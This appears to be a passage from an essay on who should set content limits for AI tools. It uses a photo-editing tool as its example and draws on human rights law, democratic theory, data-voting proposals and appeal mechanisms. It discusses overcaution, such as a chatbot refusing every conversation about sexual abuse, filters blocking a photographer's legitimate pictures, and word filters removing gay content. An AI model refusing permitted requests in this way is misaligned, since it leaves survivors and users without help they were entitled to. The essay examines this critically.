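Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should respect human rights even where national law is weak. They should consult the groups their work might affect or, if they can't, consider reasonable alternatives such as consulting credible independent experts and human rights defenders. This comes close to requiring companies to consult stand-ins, although the principles are not legally binding. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes children's best interests a primary consideration and gives children who can form their own views the right to express them.

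Some developers already borrow from human rights law. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) notes that alignment researchers have used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and compares AI models to judges because both must apply general words to cases nobody foresaw. A ban on sexual images of real people without their permission does not settle how a model should treat a breast-cancer leaflet, or a request to make the swimsuit in a holiday photo smaller. The model has to decide, which gives whoever trained it part of the power to define harm. A company could keep some control by publishing difficult cases and the answers it wants, much as courts publish their decisions.

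A separate public process could set the limits instead of the company. For example, one panel might set them for all image tools before any company consults its own users. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that a deliberative council, with expert advice, could decide how much weight each group should have. Somebody would still have to appoint such a body, so the question of who decides remains, but the people setting the limits would at least be separate from those who stand to gain by loosening them.

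### Voting on which data is harmful

Bachmann and colleagues would also let people vote at a much earlier stage, on what goes into a model's training data. Voters could not judge billions of individual items, so they would sort types of data into acceptable and unacceptable. An aggregation rule would then turn their ballots into a target mix of data. The researchers count everyone affected as a stakeholder, and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent people who lack the technical knowledge to take part.

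The choice of rule would matter. Suppose five voters in a hundred approve only of photos taken with hidden cameras. A strictly proportional rule might give such photos 5% of the data. The designers could instead exclude any type of data that 60 of the hundred reject. That would remove the hidden-camera photos, but in a country hostile to gay people it would also remove health advice for gay teenagers.

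The second danger has a precedent. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a large collection of web text that its makers had filtered with a list of banned words. They found that the filter had disproportionately removed text about gay and lesbian people, including pages that were neither sexual nor offensive.

Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders may disagree about what is harmful, but do not say exactly who the stakeholders are. They have not tested the proposal. A vote on data would also be harder to undo than a vote on a written rule, since the company might have to retrain the model.

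### When protection silences people

Limits justified as preventing harm can cause it. From 1988, a British law known as Section 28 forbade local councils to promote homosexuality. Its supporters said it protected children, but many teachers became afraid to discuss the subject at all, even with gay pupils bullied by classmates, who were among the children the law was supposed to protect. Parliament did not repeal it in England and Wales until 2003.

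Lawmakers can also override adults who are able to speak. In 2018 the US Congress made it a crime to run a website that promotes prostitution, as part of an attempt to stop sex trafficking. Many sex workers objected that they used such sites to check clients before meeting them. By March 2021 prosecutors had used the new offence once, according to the Government Accountability Office.

Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, calls taking part in lawmaking "the right of rights". He thinks that recognising someone as a rights-holder expresses confidence in her ability to think responsibly about her own and other people's interests. A company that tries to protect a competent adult from something she has asked for, without hearing her, shows no such confidence. Dworkin's requirement that people stay free to make up their own minds supports the same conclusion. It would count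 against a ban on erotica imposed because staff find it degrading, but not against an age check, which protects children and leaves adults to judge for themselves.

Leaning towards protection may still be sensible. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies to Waldron that failing to protect a right is usually a worse mistake than protecting it too much, so both legislatures and courts should be able to block a law that might violate one. This argument fits the photo tool well, because wrongly refusing an edit wastes some of a photographer's time, while wrongly permitting one may lead to a woman losing her job. The argument is weaker when too much caution also hurts vulnerable people. For example, if a chatbot refuses every conversation about sexual abuse, a survivor who has told nobody else gets no help.

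Before setting a limit, a company should ask the people it means to protect, if they can answer. If they disagree among themselves, it should look for a limit that lets each of them choose. Requiring permission from the woman in the photo does this, whereas a ban on all nudity would let other people's objections decide for her.

### The photo tool from start to finish

Each part of a fuller procedure has some precedent, though no AI company appears to have put all of them together:

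| Step | For the photo tool | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| List the people affected | People in photos, children, users, photographers, moderators | Yes, in value sensitive design. Neither the 2023 exercise nor OpenAI's survey published such a list |
| Set limits and publish reasons | No sexual edits of a real person without that person's permission | Partly. OpenAI and Anthropic publish limits and some reasons |
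| Appoint stand-ins | A victims' charity for women nobody can yet identify, and a children's advocate | Outside AI, yes. No AI company appears to have given one a formal role in a public consultation |
| Let participants decide the rest | Labels, satire, proof of permission, penalties for misuse | Partly. The public's principles shaped an experimental model in 2023, and OpenAI's survey was advisory |
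| Explain refusals | Publish the vote and the reason for not following it | Partly, by OpenAI in 2025 |
| Allow appeals | A way to challenge a picture, a refusal or the limit itself | For pictures on social networks, yes. For the limits, apparently not |

The company should list the people affected before it words the limit, because the list changes the wording. "No nudity" looks too crude once the list includes photographers and cancer charities. Including children means the company also has to consider users who pass off a fifteen-year-old's picture as an adult's, and must refuse sexual edits of a child whatever permission anyone claims to have.

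When the company publishes its reasons for a limit, it should name whom the limit protects and from what, and explain why no number of satisfied users could outweigh the injury. It should also say where the limit comes from, such as privacy law, and when somebody outside the company will review it. The stand-ins should see the draft before participants do. Even without a veto, they could publish an objection that the company would have to answer.

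Participants would still have real decisions to make, such as how a woman should show that she agreed to an edit. The company could ask her for a live video, which would stop most impostors but give the company a scan of her face. It could send her a link instead, which would be more private but make it easier for a former husband to fake her agreement. People can reasonably disagree about which is better, and the choice affects both the women who want to use the tool and those who want nothing to do with it.

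Suppose the participants then vote to allow cartoons of politicians in their underwear, and the company decides that some of these break the limit. It should publish the size of the majority, which cartoons it will refuse and why, and what would change its mind. When OpenAI's staff reviewed their survey, they gave brief reasons for setting requests aside, but participants had no formal way to respond.

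Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, shows how appeals might work. In 2024 it ruled on an AI-generated nude image that resembled an Indian public figure. A user had reported the picture on Instagram, but Meta's system automatically closed the report because nobody reviewed it within 48 hours, and then automatically closed the appeal too. Meta removed the picture only after the Board took up the case. A 2025 US law goes further by requiring platforms to take down intimate images, including fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Both remedies come after somebody has posted the picture, so they can't replace limits that stop a tool from making it.

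The photographer whose beach pictures the filter keeps blocking also needs a way to appeal, which is easy to provide because a member of staff can look at the picture. An appeal is harder to provide for a participant who thinks the limit itself is wrong, because the company that set the limit would be judging the complaint. An outside panel could hear such complaints once a year and publish its answers. Waldron is right that somebody must eventually make the final decision. In a working democracy that should be the legislature, which the participant and the woman in the photo can both vote to elect.
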